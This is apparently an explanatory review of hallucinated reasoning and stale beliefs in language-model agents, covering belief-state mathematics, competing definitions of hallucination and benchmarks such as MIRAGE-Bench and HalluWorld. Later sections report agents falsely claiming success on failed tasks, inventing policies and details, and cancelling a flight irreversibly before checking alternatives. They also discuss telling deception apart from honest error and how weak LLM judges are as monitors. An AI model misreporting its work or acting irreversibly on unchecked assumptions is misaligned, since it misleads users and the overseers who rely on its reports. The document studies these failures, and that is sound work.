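# Hallucinated reasoning and outdated beliefs in language-model agents

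## How a language-model agent keeps track of its situation

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, works through a task by acting on an environment. The environment can be, for example, a file system, a website, a database or a simulated house. The model writes an action, the surrounding program carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model chooses its next action. Each result is called an observation, and the actions and observations so far make up the history. Such agents now write and test software, search the web and operate other programs, sometimes over hundreds of steps.

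An agent seldom sees its whole environment. If it has opened three files in a project of three hundred, it must guess at the rest, and a colleague may change one of the three after the agent reads it. Agents therefore misjudge how the environment works, reason from assumptions about files they never read, and act on information that is out of date. These errors are easier to understand once we know how an agent forms a picture of its situation.

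### Reasoning and acting in one text

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave the loop its usual form by combining two ways of using language models that researchers had mostly studied separately. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but receives no outside information while it reasons. In action-only prompting, the model issues commands and reads the replies without writing any reasoning in between. With ReAct, the model alternates between writing out its reasoning and issuing commands.

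At step t, the agent's input is a context, c_t = (o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, …, o_t), made up of observations o and actions a. A policy, π(a_t | c_t), gives the probability of each possible next action. ReAct enlarges the set of possible actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. An action from L, called a thought, doesn't change the environment or produce an observation. Its only effect is to add text to the context, which the model uses to choose the next action.

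A guess that the mug is probably in the cabinet and a report that there is a mug on the countertop therefore end up as neighbouring lines of the same text. The layout shows the source of each line, but nothing in the loop checks a thought against the environment before adding it to the record.

Yao and colleagues tested the method on tasks including *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), a text game that has since become a standard test for agents. The game is set in 120 simulated kitchens, bedrooms, bathrooms and living rooms. The player gets one of six types of household task, such as putting a clean knife on a countertop or examining a book under a lamp, and types commands like "go to fridge 1" and "open fridge 1". The opening text lists the room's furniture and appliances but not what is in them, so most games begin with a search.

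The best ReAct prompt solved 71% of 134 ALFWorld games with PaLM-540B, a 2022 Google model, compared with 45% for the best action-only prompt. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 comes close to a perfect score on ALFWorld without special help. The older transcripts are still useful because they show how a thought can improve or worsen an agent's actions.

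Yao and colleagues print three attempts at the clean-knife task. The ReAct agent found a knife, noted in a thought that it next had to clean the knife at the sink, and completed the task. The action-only agent found the same knife and tried to clean it while standing at a countertop. The game returned "Nothing happens", and the agent kept repeating the same few commands. A third agent could write thoughts only to restate its current goal. It wrote "I need to find a clean knife", picked up the first knife it found, and put it down unwashed. Yao and colleagues suspect that the wording of the thought led the model to treat the knife as already clean. No observation supported that, since the word "clean" had so far appeared only in the task and in the model's own thoughts. The game also answered every thought with "OK.", which carries no information but appears in the transcript where real replies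 do.

Current products work the same way. According to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, the company's coding agent includes the earlier messages and tool calls (the model's requests to run a command or another program) in the prompt for each new turn, so the prompt grows with the conversation.

### What the observations leave out

An agent could remember everything it has read and still not know the full state of its environment, because its observations reveal only part of that state. This condition is called partial observability. Shridhar and colleagues give an example from their game. The program stores the state as a list of facts: the player is at the microwave, the mug is in the microwave, and the microwave is closed. The player reads only that the microwave is closed, so this observation doesn't tell it that the mug is inside.

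An agent can be uncertain about its situation because some of the state is hidden, and also because its actions do not always have the intended effect. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) begins with a robot in an office building that sometimes fails to move and sometimes turns too far. Its sensors are also unreliable, so it sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner. A software agent's actions can also fail partway, such as when a command times out after changing only some of the files.

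The situation can also change without the agent doing anything, for example when another user edits the document, a shop raises a price, or a login expires. These changes usually produce no observation, so the agent finds out only if it looks again.

Of the three kinds of uncertainty, ALFWorld contains only the first, because fixed rules determine what each command does and the state changes only in response to the agent's actions. A high score shows that an agent can search a house where nothing moves unless the agent moves it. It is little evidence that the same agent can manage a shared calendar, which other people can change.

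### The belief state

There is a standard answer to the question of what an ideal agent would keep in mind under these conditions. Operations researchers worked it out, and Kaelbling and colleagues brought it into artificial intelligence. The agent keeps a belief state, which is a probability for each possible state of the environment given the history h_t:

b_t(s) = P(s_t = s | h_t)

Two functions describe how the environment behaves. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o once action a has led to s′. After each action the agent updates its belief in two parts. It first predicts, by spreading its old belief over the states the action could have led to:

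predicted(s′) = Σ T(s, a, s′) · b(s), summed over every state s

It then conditions on the observation. Each predicted probability is multiplied by the chance of seeing o in that state, and a division makes the results add up to 1:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · predicted(s′) / P(o | a, b)

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with four squares in a row. The third square is the goal, and the other three look alike. The agent can step east or west, but one step in ten goes the wrong way, and a step into a wall leaves it where it is. It is equally likely to start in any of the three plain squares, so its initial belief state is (0.333, 0.333, 0, 0.333). It steps east and does not see the goal. Prediction alone gives (0.067, 0.3, 0.333, 0.3). Since the agent would have recognised the goal, conditioning sets the third number to zero and rescales the others, which gives (0.1, 0.45, 0, 0.45). After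 a second step east, again without seeing the goal, the belief state is (0.1, 0.164, 0, 0.736). The agent is now fairly sure that it started in the square at the east end, although it has seen only plain squares.

An agent that computes its belief state correctly can discard its history of actions and observations because, as Kaelbling and colleagues point out, the history would add nothing about the present that the belief state doesn't already contain. But if the agent keeps only the most probable state, it loses the difference between being 51% and 99% sure, which often determines what it should do next.

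An agent has to decide whether to look before it acts. An information-gathering action, such as reading a sign or opening a drawer, is one the agent takes to reduce its uncertainty. The mathematics does not put these actions in a separate category, because nearly every action both changes the world and gives the agent information. A robot that stops to ask for directions uses up time, and a robot that drives into a wall learns that the corridor is a dead end. Gathering information is worthwhile when the expected improvement in later decisions outweighs what the agent gives up to get it.

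### A mug in one of five places

In one of the ALFWorld tasks that Kumar and colleagues print, the agent must put a clean mug in the coffee machine. The kitchen has 25 places where things might be. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose there are only five, and that the agent starts with the invented probabilities in the first column of numbers below.

| Place | At the start | After an empty search of the cabinet | After a 10% chance that someone moved the mug |
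|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet | 0.4 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Countertop | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Shelf | 0.1 | 0.167 | 0.17 |
| Sink | 0.1 | 0.167 | 0.17 |
| Microwave | 0.1 | 0.167 | 0.17 |

The agent opens the cabinet, the most likely place, and finds it empty. Opening a door does not move a mug, so the prediction step changes nothing. Conditioning sets the cabinet's probability to zero and divides the other four probabilities by their sum, 0.6. The countertop rises to 0.5 and each of the other three places rises to 0.167, so the agent has learned about the mug's location without seeing it. Kumar and colleagues use this rule to track objects in ALFWorld, starting with equal probabilities for every place where the game could have put the object.

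Now suppose that other people live in the house, unlike in ALFWorld, and there is a 10% chance that one of them has just moved the mug to a place drawn at random from all five. This is a prediction step with no observation after it. Each new probability is 0.9 times the old one, in case nobody moved the mug, plus 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, in case somebody did. The countertop's probability falls slightly to 0.47, the shelf, sink and microwave each come to 0.17, and the cabinet rises from 0 to 0.02.

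The probabilities in the starting column can also be used to calculate how much an agent would gain by asking where the mug is. An agent that searches in order of probability needs 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × (3 + 4 + 5) = 2.2 visits on average to reach the mug. If it could ask someone who knows where the mug is, it would need only one visit. Asking is worthwhile as long as it takes less effort than 1.2 visits.

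### Reconstructing the situation from text

A language model does not compute this update explicitly. Nothing in the ReAct loop stores a number for the cabinet or the shelf. The context holds only text, and the model has to reconstruct the current state from it at each step. Writing the calculation into the program would require a list of every possible state and correct versions of T and O, which are available for a kitchen game but not for the web.

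Kumar and colleagues describe the result as a double burden, because the model has to keep track of uncertainty implicitly while also deciding what to do. Some recent methods reduce this burden by writing the belief state down. Kumar and colleagues suggest that Sonnet 4.6 does so well on ALFWorld without this help because a strong model may not need it in an easy setting. On BabyAI, a grid game in which the agent sees only the squares in its field of view, the same model had more room to improve, and an explicit belief state helped it substantially.

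The mug example shows what can go wrong when the reconstruction fails. One problem is that the agent may not know all the places a mug can be. Suppose this household sometimes leaves mugs in the garbage can, but the garbage can is missing from the agent's table of probabilities and so effectively has a probability of zero. Conditioning only multiplies and rescales probabilities, so that zero stays zero however many empty shelves the agent inspects. The agent can search all five listed places correctly and still have no idea where to look next, because its knowledge of the house was incomplete before it started.

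An agent can also report an observation it never made. Halfway through the search, the model writes that the mug was in the microwave, though it never opened the microwave. The probability for the microwave in the belief state should still be 0.17, but the context now contains a sentence that puts it at 1, and the model will read that sentence again at every later step. The unwashed knife of 2022 seems to have been an error of this kind.

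The remaining error is to trust a search made before the mug moved. The agent did look in the cabinet, and the cabinet was empty at the time. The line reporting this stays in the context unchanged, but it becomes weaker evidence with each step. If the 10% chance of a move applies at every step and the agent makes no new observation, the probability that the mug is in the cabinet after n steps is 0.2 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ). That is 0.02 after one step, 0.08 after five and 0.13 after ten, and it approaches 0.2, the probability for a mug that is equally likely to be in any of the five places. If someone has put the mug back in the cabinet, an agent that still counts the cabinet as empty will search the other four places, find nothing, and see no reason in its record to check the cabinet again.

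## When a mistaken action counts as a hallucination

Researchers disagree about which of an agent's errors, such as those in the search for the mug, to call hallucinations. Every published hallucination rate therefore depends on which errors the researchers counted.

Researchers used "hallucination" in different ways before there were language-model agents. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to work on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Researchers who studied automatic summaries applied it to any statement that the source document did not support, even a true one. Later, as models began to answer questions without a source document, the term came to mean a fluent statement that is false. The older and newer tests can give opposite results. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that reads a passage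 giving Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street. When a user asks where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is a hallucination under the older test because it contradicts the passage, but not under the newer one because it is true of the real world.

### Three definitions

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares an agent's action with the text the agent has read, and counts the action as a hallucination if it is unfaithful to the task instructions, the history of earlier actions and results, or the current observation. For example, the agent might pursue a goal the user never set, redo a finished step, or click a button that is not on the page. Zhang and colleagues treat hallucinated actions as a subset of wrong actions. An agent can also act wrongly because it doesn't know the software, plans badly, or has lost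 part of its history to the limit on how much text it can read at once.

Liu and colleagues compare claims with a world. Whoever runs the evaluation must first specify a reference world W, which fixes the possible states, the possible histories and the rules. A view function V determines which part of W the model can see, and a conflict policy P determines which source prevails when two disagree. A truth function T then marks each claim c, given the input x, as true, false or unknown. If C(y) is the set of claims in the output y that the user can observe, y hallucinates when

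T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in C(y)

In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to click "Submit" on a payment form whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". The agent writes that it will click Submit and issues a command to click a button with that name. The page is the reference world, and by policy it overrides the instruction, so the claim that a Submit button exists is false. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) adopts this definition and applies it in simulated worlds where a program can look up whether each claim is true.

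A survey by Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, uses the broadest of the definitions and sorts hallucinations by the stage of the agent's work where they arise. A reasoning hallucination is a plan that looks plausible but is logically flawed or unsupported. In an execution hallucination, the agent claims to have completed a step that it never performed. The other types concern perception, memory and communication between agents. The survey lists steps in the wrong order among the causes of reasoning hallucinations, so an agent that puts a dirty mug in the coffee machine and only then plans to wash it would be hallucinating. Zhang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues would both call that a planning error.

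### Where the definitions disagree

An agent reads a shared calendar, sees that a meeting room is free at three o'clock, and tells its user so ten minutes later. In the meantime, a colleague has booked the room. By Zhang and colleagues' definition, the agent has not hallucinated, because everything it read supports the statement. By Liu and colleagues' definition, it has hallucinated if the evaluator's reference world is the calendar as it now stands, but not if it is the calendar page as the agent last saw it. Their definition can apply even when the model lacks access to the correct information, as when a model with no documents to consult names the wrong Nobel laureate. Lin and colleagues would classify the error as a memorization hallucination, because the agent relied on an outdated memory without checking it.

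Zhang and colleagues' verdict would change if a notice of the booking had reached the agent before it answered, because the agent would then be ignoring an observation. Judging the agent's reasoning therefore requires knowing both what was true and what had entered its context before it answered.

A reasonable inference can also be false when nothing has changed. Suppose a coding agent opens eleven packages in a project, finds a "tests" folder in each, and states that the twelfth package has one too, when in fact it has none. The observations support the inference, so neither Zhang and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues have a clear reason to call it a hallucination, although neither definition specifies how much support is enough. Liu and colleagues' rule counts the unqualified statement as a hallucination because it is false. If the agent had written that the folder "probably" exists, the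 statement would fall outside their definition, unless it gave a testable probability, such as 70%. Whether the same belief counts as a hallucination can therefore depend on its wording. Even an agent with a perfectly computed belief state is wrong one time in ten about the things it believes with 90% confidence, and those errors don't indicate bad reasoning.

The opposite problem is a statement that no evidence supports or refutes. Zhang and colleagues found one in the records of TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm in which language models play the agent's colleagues. An agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked the chief technology officer to approve taking some code repositories offline for a security inspection. When she asked how long they would be unavailable, the agent replied that the inspection should take "about 1-2 weeks", although it had read nothing about the duration.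 Zhang and colleagues consider this a typical hallucination. Liu and colleagues' rule would not count it as one, because the simulated firm contains no fact about the length of the inspection, so the claim's truth is unknown. The test of support is more useful here, because anyone relying on the answer would want to know that the agent had made it up.

An agent can also do the right thing for an invented reason. Suppose an airline's agent refunds a ticket that the rules allow it to refund, but tells the customer that a nonexistent 48-hour grace period applies. Liu and colleagues' rule covers the false claim only if the customer can see it, not if it appears only in the agent's private reasoning. Lin and colleagues' definition covers the unsupported plan either way. Zhang and colleagues' definition gives conflicting results, since the reason is unfaithful to the instructions but the refund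 is not a wrong action. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for tracing hallucinations to their origin, classes a run as hallucinated only if its final answer is wrong, so this run would not count.

Judging by results alone can hide many such cases. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined runs by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench, a test of simulated customer service. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark scored as successes had violated some requirement of procedure or customer service. The violations included invented policies, prices and confirmation numbers, but also forbidden actions and ignored preferences, so the figures are only an upper limit on how often the agents took the right action on invented grounds. GPT-5 also served as the judge, which makes the exact percentages less certain.

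The hardest case is a report that the agent knows is false, as when it reads that its tests failed but tells the user they passed. The report meets Zhang and colleagues' definition because it is unfaithful to an observation. It also resembles Lin and colleagues' execution hallucination, but they attribute hallucinations to overconfidence, and this agent is not overconfident. Under Liu and colleagues' formal rule, the report is a hallucination because it is false. In their discussion, however, they reserve "hallucination" for incorrect beliefs and exclude models that know they are uncertain but have learned to sound sure.

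False reports of this kind are common, but it is seldom clear from the text what the agent believed. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, analysed 9,876 runs on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, by models including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The agent's last message claimed success in 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed retail runs, but in 3% of failed telecom runs, where the simulated user could also check the state of the system. An agent that reports a refund when the database shows none could be honestly mistaken or lying.

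Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Hallucination to Scheming* that hallucination and deception differ in what best explains the output, and that the output alone cannot distinguish them. Evidence of deception would include false statements that become more frequent when misleading someone is advantageous, or reasoning text in which the model plans to mislead. Researchers can also probe the model's internal representations for a conflict between what it encodes as true and what it writes.

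Knowing that a statement is false is also not enough to make it deceptive. *Telling FIBS* (2026) defines a knowing falsehood as a statement the model believes to be false, whatever its purpose. For deception, *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) also requires a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a false belief. Both definitions depend on what the model believes, which is hard to establish. One kind of evidence *Telling FIBS* accepts is that the model has learned to predict a body of text it could not predict well without having absorbed the fact.

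### Telling the failures apart

Much of the disagreement arises because people use "hallucination" without distinguishing whether the agent's context supports a belief from whether the belief is true. The table separates these two questions and applies them to the search for a mug.

| Failure | What to look for | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported belief | Nothing in the context gives adequate reason for the belief, or something there contradicts it | The agent writes that the mug is in the microwave, which it never opened |
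| Stale belief | An earlier observation supports the belief, but the world has since changed | The agent rules out the cabinet, which was empty until someone put the mug back |
| Missing knowledge | The agent lacks a fact about the environment or how it works | The agent doesn't know that mugs can be in the garbage can |
| Bad planning | The relevant beliefs are correct, but the action serves the goal poorly | The agent knows the mug is dirty and puts it in the coffee machine unwashed |
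| Deception | Evidence beyond the false statement shows that the agent believed otherwise and meant to mislead | The agent notes that it never found the mug, then reports success so that the task will count as complete |

Hallucinated reasoning, in the narrow sense, is reasoning that treats an unsupported belief as if the agent had observed it. The belief may still be true. For example, an agent may assume without evidence that the mug is in the microwave and happen to be right. The table has no separate row for well-supported inferences that prove false, because an agent that reasons well under uncertainty will sometimes be wrong.

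A gap in an agent's knowledge can lead to an unsupported belief. For example, an agent that doesn't know about the garbage can might conclude that there is no mug in the house. Whether a belief is unsupported or stale affects the choice of remedy, because rereading the context can expose a belief that nothing there supports, but not a stale belief if the agent never received information about the change.

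### Testing agents at the point of decision

Zhang and colleagues built MIRAGE-Bench to measure hallucinated actions under controlled conditions. This is difficult because two runs of the same task soon diverge, so an agent may hallucinate in one and never reach the same situation in the other. They ran agents in six existing test environments, looked for steps at which hallucinations tended to occur, and saved a snapshot of everything the agent had read up to that point. They kept a snapshot only if it contained enough information for a correct decision. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote variants of some of the snapshots, for example by changing the question that a colleague in the task asks.

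Each model then received a snapshot and wrote its reasoning and next action. The experimenters did not carry out the action. Every model therefore faced the same situation, but the test cannot show whether an agent would have noticed its mistake one step later.

The snapshots cover six kinds of risky situation. The last column gives the lowest and highest hallucination rates among the thirteen models in the published results.

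| Situation | What the agent faces | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope query | A colleague asks something that the agent has no information about | 0.27–0.50 |
| Unexpected transition | An action fails to change the page as the agent intended | 0.21–0.56 |
| Unachievable goal | The user asks for something that doesn't exist, such as sorting a list by a missing column | 0.35–0.65 |
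| Ill-specified instructions | A bug report includes a plausible but wrong diagnosis | 0.05–0.49 |
| Flawed history | The agent has been repeating a useless action | 0.21–0.59 |
| Flawed history | The agent's test output shows that its repair has failed | 0.07–0.40 |
| Pop-up distraction | An advertisement or update notice appears on the page | 0–0.15 |

Average hallucination rates across all the situations ranged from 0.257 for DeepSeek-reasoner to 0.442 for Llama-3.1-70B. DeepSeek-reasoner's score is incomplete because some snapshots were too long for it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest complete score, 0.290. Newer models have since replaced these, which date from 2024 and 2025. The rates are also a poor guide to how often the models hallucinated in ordinary work, because Zhang and colleagues selected moments when hallucination was likely.

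When a user misdiagnoses a bug, an agent that accepts the diagnosis is faithful to its instructions but is scored as hallucinating because the code contradicts them. Zhang and colleagues sensibly expect a coding agent to check such diagnoses against the code, but their three-part definition has no rule for choosing between conflicting sources. The conflict policy in Liu and colleagues' definition would make that rule explicit.

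### The misdirected password

Zhang and colleagues' most serious example also comes from TheAgentCompany. The agent has to tell several employees that their passwords break the company's rules and ask each for a new one. It writes to Mike Chen first and must then switch to its chat with Mark Johnson. It chooses the right button but adds Mark's username to the click command, which does not accept one. The command fails, and the page still shows the chat with Mike.

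The next observation shows this in its list of the elements on the page. The agent still acts as if it had reached Mark's chat and sends Mike the message containing Mark's old password. If Mike replies with a new password of his own, the agent may mistake it for Mark's and set it for both accounts.

The agent made two errors. The faulty click came from what Zhang and colleagues describe as limited knowledge of how web pages work. The belief that the chat had changed was unsupported, and the page contradicted it. When several steps go wrong, *AgentHallu* assigns responsibility to the earliest step whose correction would have led to the right result, which here would be the click. Such attributions are hard even for people. The benchmark's annotators initially agreed on whether a run contained a hallucination in 98.9% of cases, but on the responsible step in only 77.9%.

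The second error matters more for preventing the leak, because a click can fail for many reasons, including a slow network, and an agent that checked the name on the page before sending would have caught any such failure.

To test other models for the same weakness, Zhang and colleagues edited records of an agent switching between chats. They replaced the page after each switch with the page before it, so every switch appeared to have failed. One model wrote that it should now be in a chat with a colleague, Huang Jie, and typed a question meant for her into the chat still open. Others noticed the failure and clicked again. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest hallucination rate in this situation, at 0.205, and two Llama models had the highest, at 0.564.

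### How far to trust the judge

A language model, o4-mini, also did the scoring. For each type of situation, it received a description of the trap along with the tested model's reasoning and action. It gave 2 points for a faithful response, 1 for an incomplete one, such as continuing to search for a missing button, and 0 for a hallucination. The hallucination rate is the share of snapshots that scored 0.

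Zhang and colleagues compared the judge, o4-mini, with human labels on 160 samples, and the two agreed in 75.6% of cases. On hallucinated responses alone, they agreed in 78.9%. Two alternative judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each reached 76.9% agreement overall. The judge is accurate enough to establish that the tested models hallucinated often in these situations, but not to rank models with close scores, such as GPT-4o at 0.339 and Qwen2.5-32B at 0.324. The repeated runs do not settle the order either, because one table gives GPT-4o an average rate of 0.302 over three runs and another gives 0.415, although the results for the individual situations fit the lower figure.

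Judges may do worse when their prompt doesn't describe the trap. Advani gave five models whole customer-service runs and asked whether the agent had succeeded. Even with the full task specification, none scored above 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judges tended to accept a confident closing message as evidence that the work was done. MIRAGE-Bench's judge had an easier task because its prompt described the trap and it assessed only one decision. Its agreement with people is therefore a poor guide to how well a similar judge would monitor an agent at work.

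### Which failures recur elsewhere

Several of the errors in MIRAGE-Bench also appear in tests by other groups. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) reviewed 27 papers from 2023 to 2026, covering 19 benchmarks. They grouped more than sixty named types of error into six clusters: tool use, planning under constraints, long tasks, coordination between agents, safety, and faults in the benchmarks themselves. Their review is a narrative one without a pre-registered protocol, and they acknowledge that another team might have grouped the errors differently.

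The tool-use papers repeatedly describe agents that call tools that don't exist or supply parameter values that nobody gave them. On NoisyToolBench, a test with deliberately incomplete requests, models tended to make up a plausible value for a missing parameter when they should have asked the user. The agent that promised a one-to-two-week inspection similarly made up a detail in conversation.

In long tasks, agents lose track of the goal, reread files they have already processed, and repeat commands that have failed. One study in the review found that web agents succeeded on 40–50% of tasks in short form but on fewer than 10% when the same tasks came after a long history, although the relevant information was still in the context. Albayaydh and colleagues also describe a "no-recovery bottleneck", in which an agent that has accepted a wrong intermediate state often fails to detect and undo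 the error, which then carries over into later steps.

These papers mostly classify what agents did, but the same behaviour can have different causes. An agent may repeat a failed command because it believes the command worked, because it knows no alternative, or because it plans badly. The review therefore cannot give the relative frequency of unsupported beliefs, stale beliefs and the other failures in the diagnostic table. Its figures also do not describe current models, since many come from systems of 2023 and 2024. Albayaydh and colleagues found clear progress in choosing the right tool for a single call, in well-specified coding tasks and in short web tasks. On WebArena, a set of simulated websites, the best reported success rate rose from about 14% to 61.7% in roughly eighteen months.

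## Incomplete knowledge of the environment

Many wrong actions occur because the agent doesn't know the environment's current state, how an action would change that state, or how much its evidence leaves uncertain. In terms of the belief state, these gaps correspond to a poor estimate of b(s), a wrong transition function T, and a failure to notice that b(s) is still spread over several states.

### Three kinds of missing knowledge

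To run part of a project, a coding agent has to know where the project keeps its code. In one example from *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026), an agent tried to load a module called textual.src, but the folders were nested the other way round, as src/textual, so the command could not work. Shan and colleagues searched 4,398 recorded runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model repair software, for commands that relied on a file, module or tool feature that didn't exist. They found at least one such command in 46.6% of failed runs and 32.3% of successful ones. The overall share, 43.9%, mostly reflects failed runs, which outnumbered successful ones by about four to one. In 30.3% of the episodes they traced, the agent never got the intended command to work.

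An agent can also see everything in front of it and still choose badly because it is wrong about the rules. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) consists of games with hidden rules, some of which contradict common sense. In one game, a player gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch, not by working hard. An agent that chooses hard work is acting on a sensible belief about offices that is false in this game.

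The third gap is in the agent's evidence. Suppose a customer asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next departure. The agent should check that such a seat is available before it cancels anything. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) saw leading models cancel first, find no suitable alternative, and then tell the customer that the rebooking had failed. Not knowing about the seat did no harm until the agent cancelled the flight, which it couldn't undo. *Before Agents Decide* (2026) argues that agents already have many of the tools they need to gather evidence, but are less able to judge whether they have enough.

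### How HalluWorld separates them

A failed action seldom shows which gap in the agent's knowledge caused it. HalluWorld, published by Liu and colleagues in May 2026, uses separate questions to test what a model knows. Under their reference-world definition, each question has a known answer, and a program marks the model's reply.

The questions come from gridworlds, chess and terminal sessions. The 839 gridworld questions cover 33 levels, which are small maps with walls, doors, keys, balls and hazards such as rising floods and rivers that carry objects along. For the roughly 350 chess questions, the model reads a position or only a list of moves, and a chess engine determines the right answers. The 529 terminal questions concern recorded command-line sessions from 110 software tasks, and the model receives up to 60,000 characters of commands and output with each question. Liu and colleagues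 had GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, produce these sessions because they expected its muddled work to leave more outdated and contradictory evidence. GPT-5.4 then wrote the terminal questions and answers from the recorded output and file changes, so their accuracy depends on whether it understood the sessions correctly.

| Kind of question | What the model has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
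| Perceptual | Read something off the current observation | How many blue balls do you see? |
| Memory | Keep track of earlier observations | How many black pieces did these moves capture? |
| Causal | Work out what an action did or would do | Would the error have disappeared if the agent had edited the other file? |
| Uncertainty | Recognise what the evidence cannot settle | What is in a sealed room that the player never saw? |
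| Compound | Combine evidence from several places | Which kind of edit accompanied every change to the folder? |

Chess has no uncertainty questions, because the board always settles the current position.

### Where the errors fall

The next table gives the percentage of wrong answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Both used extended thinking, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. GPT-5.5 had the lowest overall error rate of any tested model in all three settings.

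| Kind of question | Gridworld, GPT-5.5 | Gridworld, Opus 4.6 | Chess, GPT-5.5 | Chess, Opus 4.6 | Terminal, GPT-5.5 | Terminal, Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | 0.4 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 22.7 | 0.9 | 9.5 |
| Memory | 5.9 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 10.2 |
| Causal | 25.3 | 25.2 | 1.0 | 48.0 | 0.9 | 10.4 |
| Uncertainty | 0.1 | 3.4 | – | – | 23.1 | 39.4 |
| Compound | 2.7 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 1.9 | 9.4 |
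| All questions | 5.0 | 6.4 | 0.3 | 24.7 | 5.9 | 15.7 |

In the gridworlds, both models could read a scene well but often failed to predict what would happen in it. Two of the causal levels have the same layout, but in one a gate stays open once the player has triggered it, and in the other it locks again when the player takes the key away. GPT-5.5 answered 37.5% of the questions wrongly in the first level and 17.5% in the second, even though each level's rule is posted on a notice board.

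The contrast between 0.4% and 25.3% may overstate the difference between seeing and predicting. All causal levels used a text format that combined a list of objects, a map drawn in characters, and earlier observations. The perceptual levels used only the list or the map, so some of the additional errors could come from the longer, busier text.

GPT-5.5 answered almost all causal questions about chess and the terminal correctly, possibly because chess rules and common commands appear often in training data, while the behaviour of the gridworld's gates and floods does not. If so, its gridworld errors came from unfamiliar rules rather than weak reasoning about consequences. Unfamiliar rules don't explain why Opus 4.6 got 48% of the causal chess questions wrong, since the rules of chess surely appear many times in its training data.

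The uncertainty questions, by contrast, were easy in the gridworlds, where a room the player never entered is plainly unknown, but were the hardest kind in the terminal. In one session, a script saved what looked like a newly trained model without running any training. The question was whether the saved file reflects the training data. The file exists and has the expected name, so a careless reader would say yes. An agent that made this mistake at work might deliver the untrained model as finished.

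### When a written notice disagrees with the scene

Several gridworld levels include signs and notice boards, some accurate and some false. Liu and colleagues instructed the models to give the player's own observations precedence, but conclude that models consistently give more weight to written text than to what they can observe. In one level, a signpost makes three false claims about a room in full view, and even strong models partly relied on it. In another, a board lists where objects were before a river started to carry them away. GPT-5.5 answered 10.0% of the questions incorrectly after six steps and 22.9% after nine.

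Most surprisingly, Opus 4.6 with thinking turned off gave more wrong answers to questions about the gate that stays open when a board correctly stated the rule (42.0%) than when there was no board (28.4%). Liu and colleagues suggest that written rules can disrupt a model's reasoning whether or not they are accurate.

The detailed results are less uniform than this conclusion. Across the fifteen model configurations, the accurate board raised the error rate for five, lowered it for eight and made no difference for two. The effect of replacing the accurate board with a false one also varied. With the same layout, the error rate rose from 35.7% to 45.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 without thinking but fell from 37.5% to 25.0% for GPT-5.5.

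The chess test gives cleaner evidence. Liu and colleagues added a line of standard chess notation with two pieces swapped, but left the drawn board correct. The error rate rose from 0.3% to 4.0% for GPT-5.5 and from 2.0% to 6.0% for o3, an older OpenAI model. Misleading text can therefore cause errors in models that otherwise read the board almost perfectly, though the effect here was small.

### Does more thinking help?

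Thinking made the two Claude models worse at causal gridworld questions. Opus 4.6's error rate rose from 20.1% to 25.2% and Sonnet 4.6's from 19.7% to 24.0%, although both models improved on perceptual questions. Liu and colleagues hypothesize that predicting several steps ahead gives a model more chances to invent plausible intermediate states, and that longer reasoning adds to those chances. They did not test this directly. GPT-5.5's causal error rate stayed between 24.5% and 25.9% regardless of the amount of thinking.

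In the terminal, thinking generally reduced errors. Sonnet 4.6's overall error rate fell steadily from 20.8% with no thinking to 13.8% at the highest setting, and GPT-5.5's fell from 13.6% to 5.9% at medium and 3.4% at high. On the uncertainty questions, however, GPT-5.5's error rate rose from 19.2% without thinking to 23.1% at medium, then fell to 15.7% at high. The table shows the medium result, which is not GPT-5.5's best.

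Comparisons between different models are less reliable because, in the terminal test, the models that used thinking could write up to 16,384 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the others only 256. That limit leaves little room to work through a long session before answering. The thinking models had error rates of 5.9% to 21.0%, and the others had rates of 26.3% to 56.5%. Liu and colleagues treat this gap as an upper limit on the difference in ability.

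### From answers to actions

Most HalluWorld results come from asking a model about a record it did not produce. An agent that wrongly predicts an action's effect may try the action, see what happens and recover. An agent may also answer "cannot determine" when asked, but act anyway when it has a task to finish.

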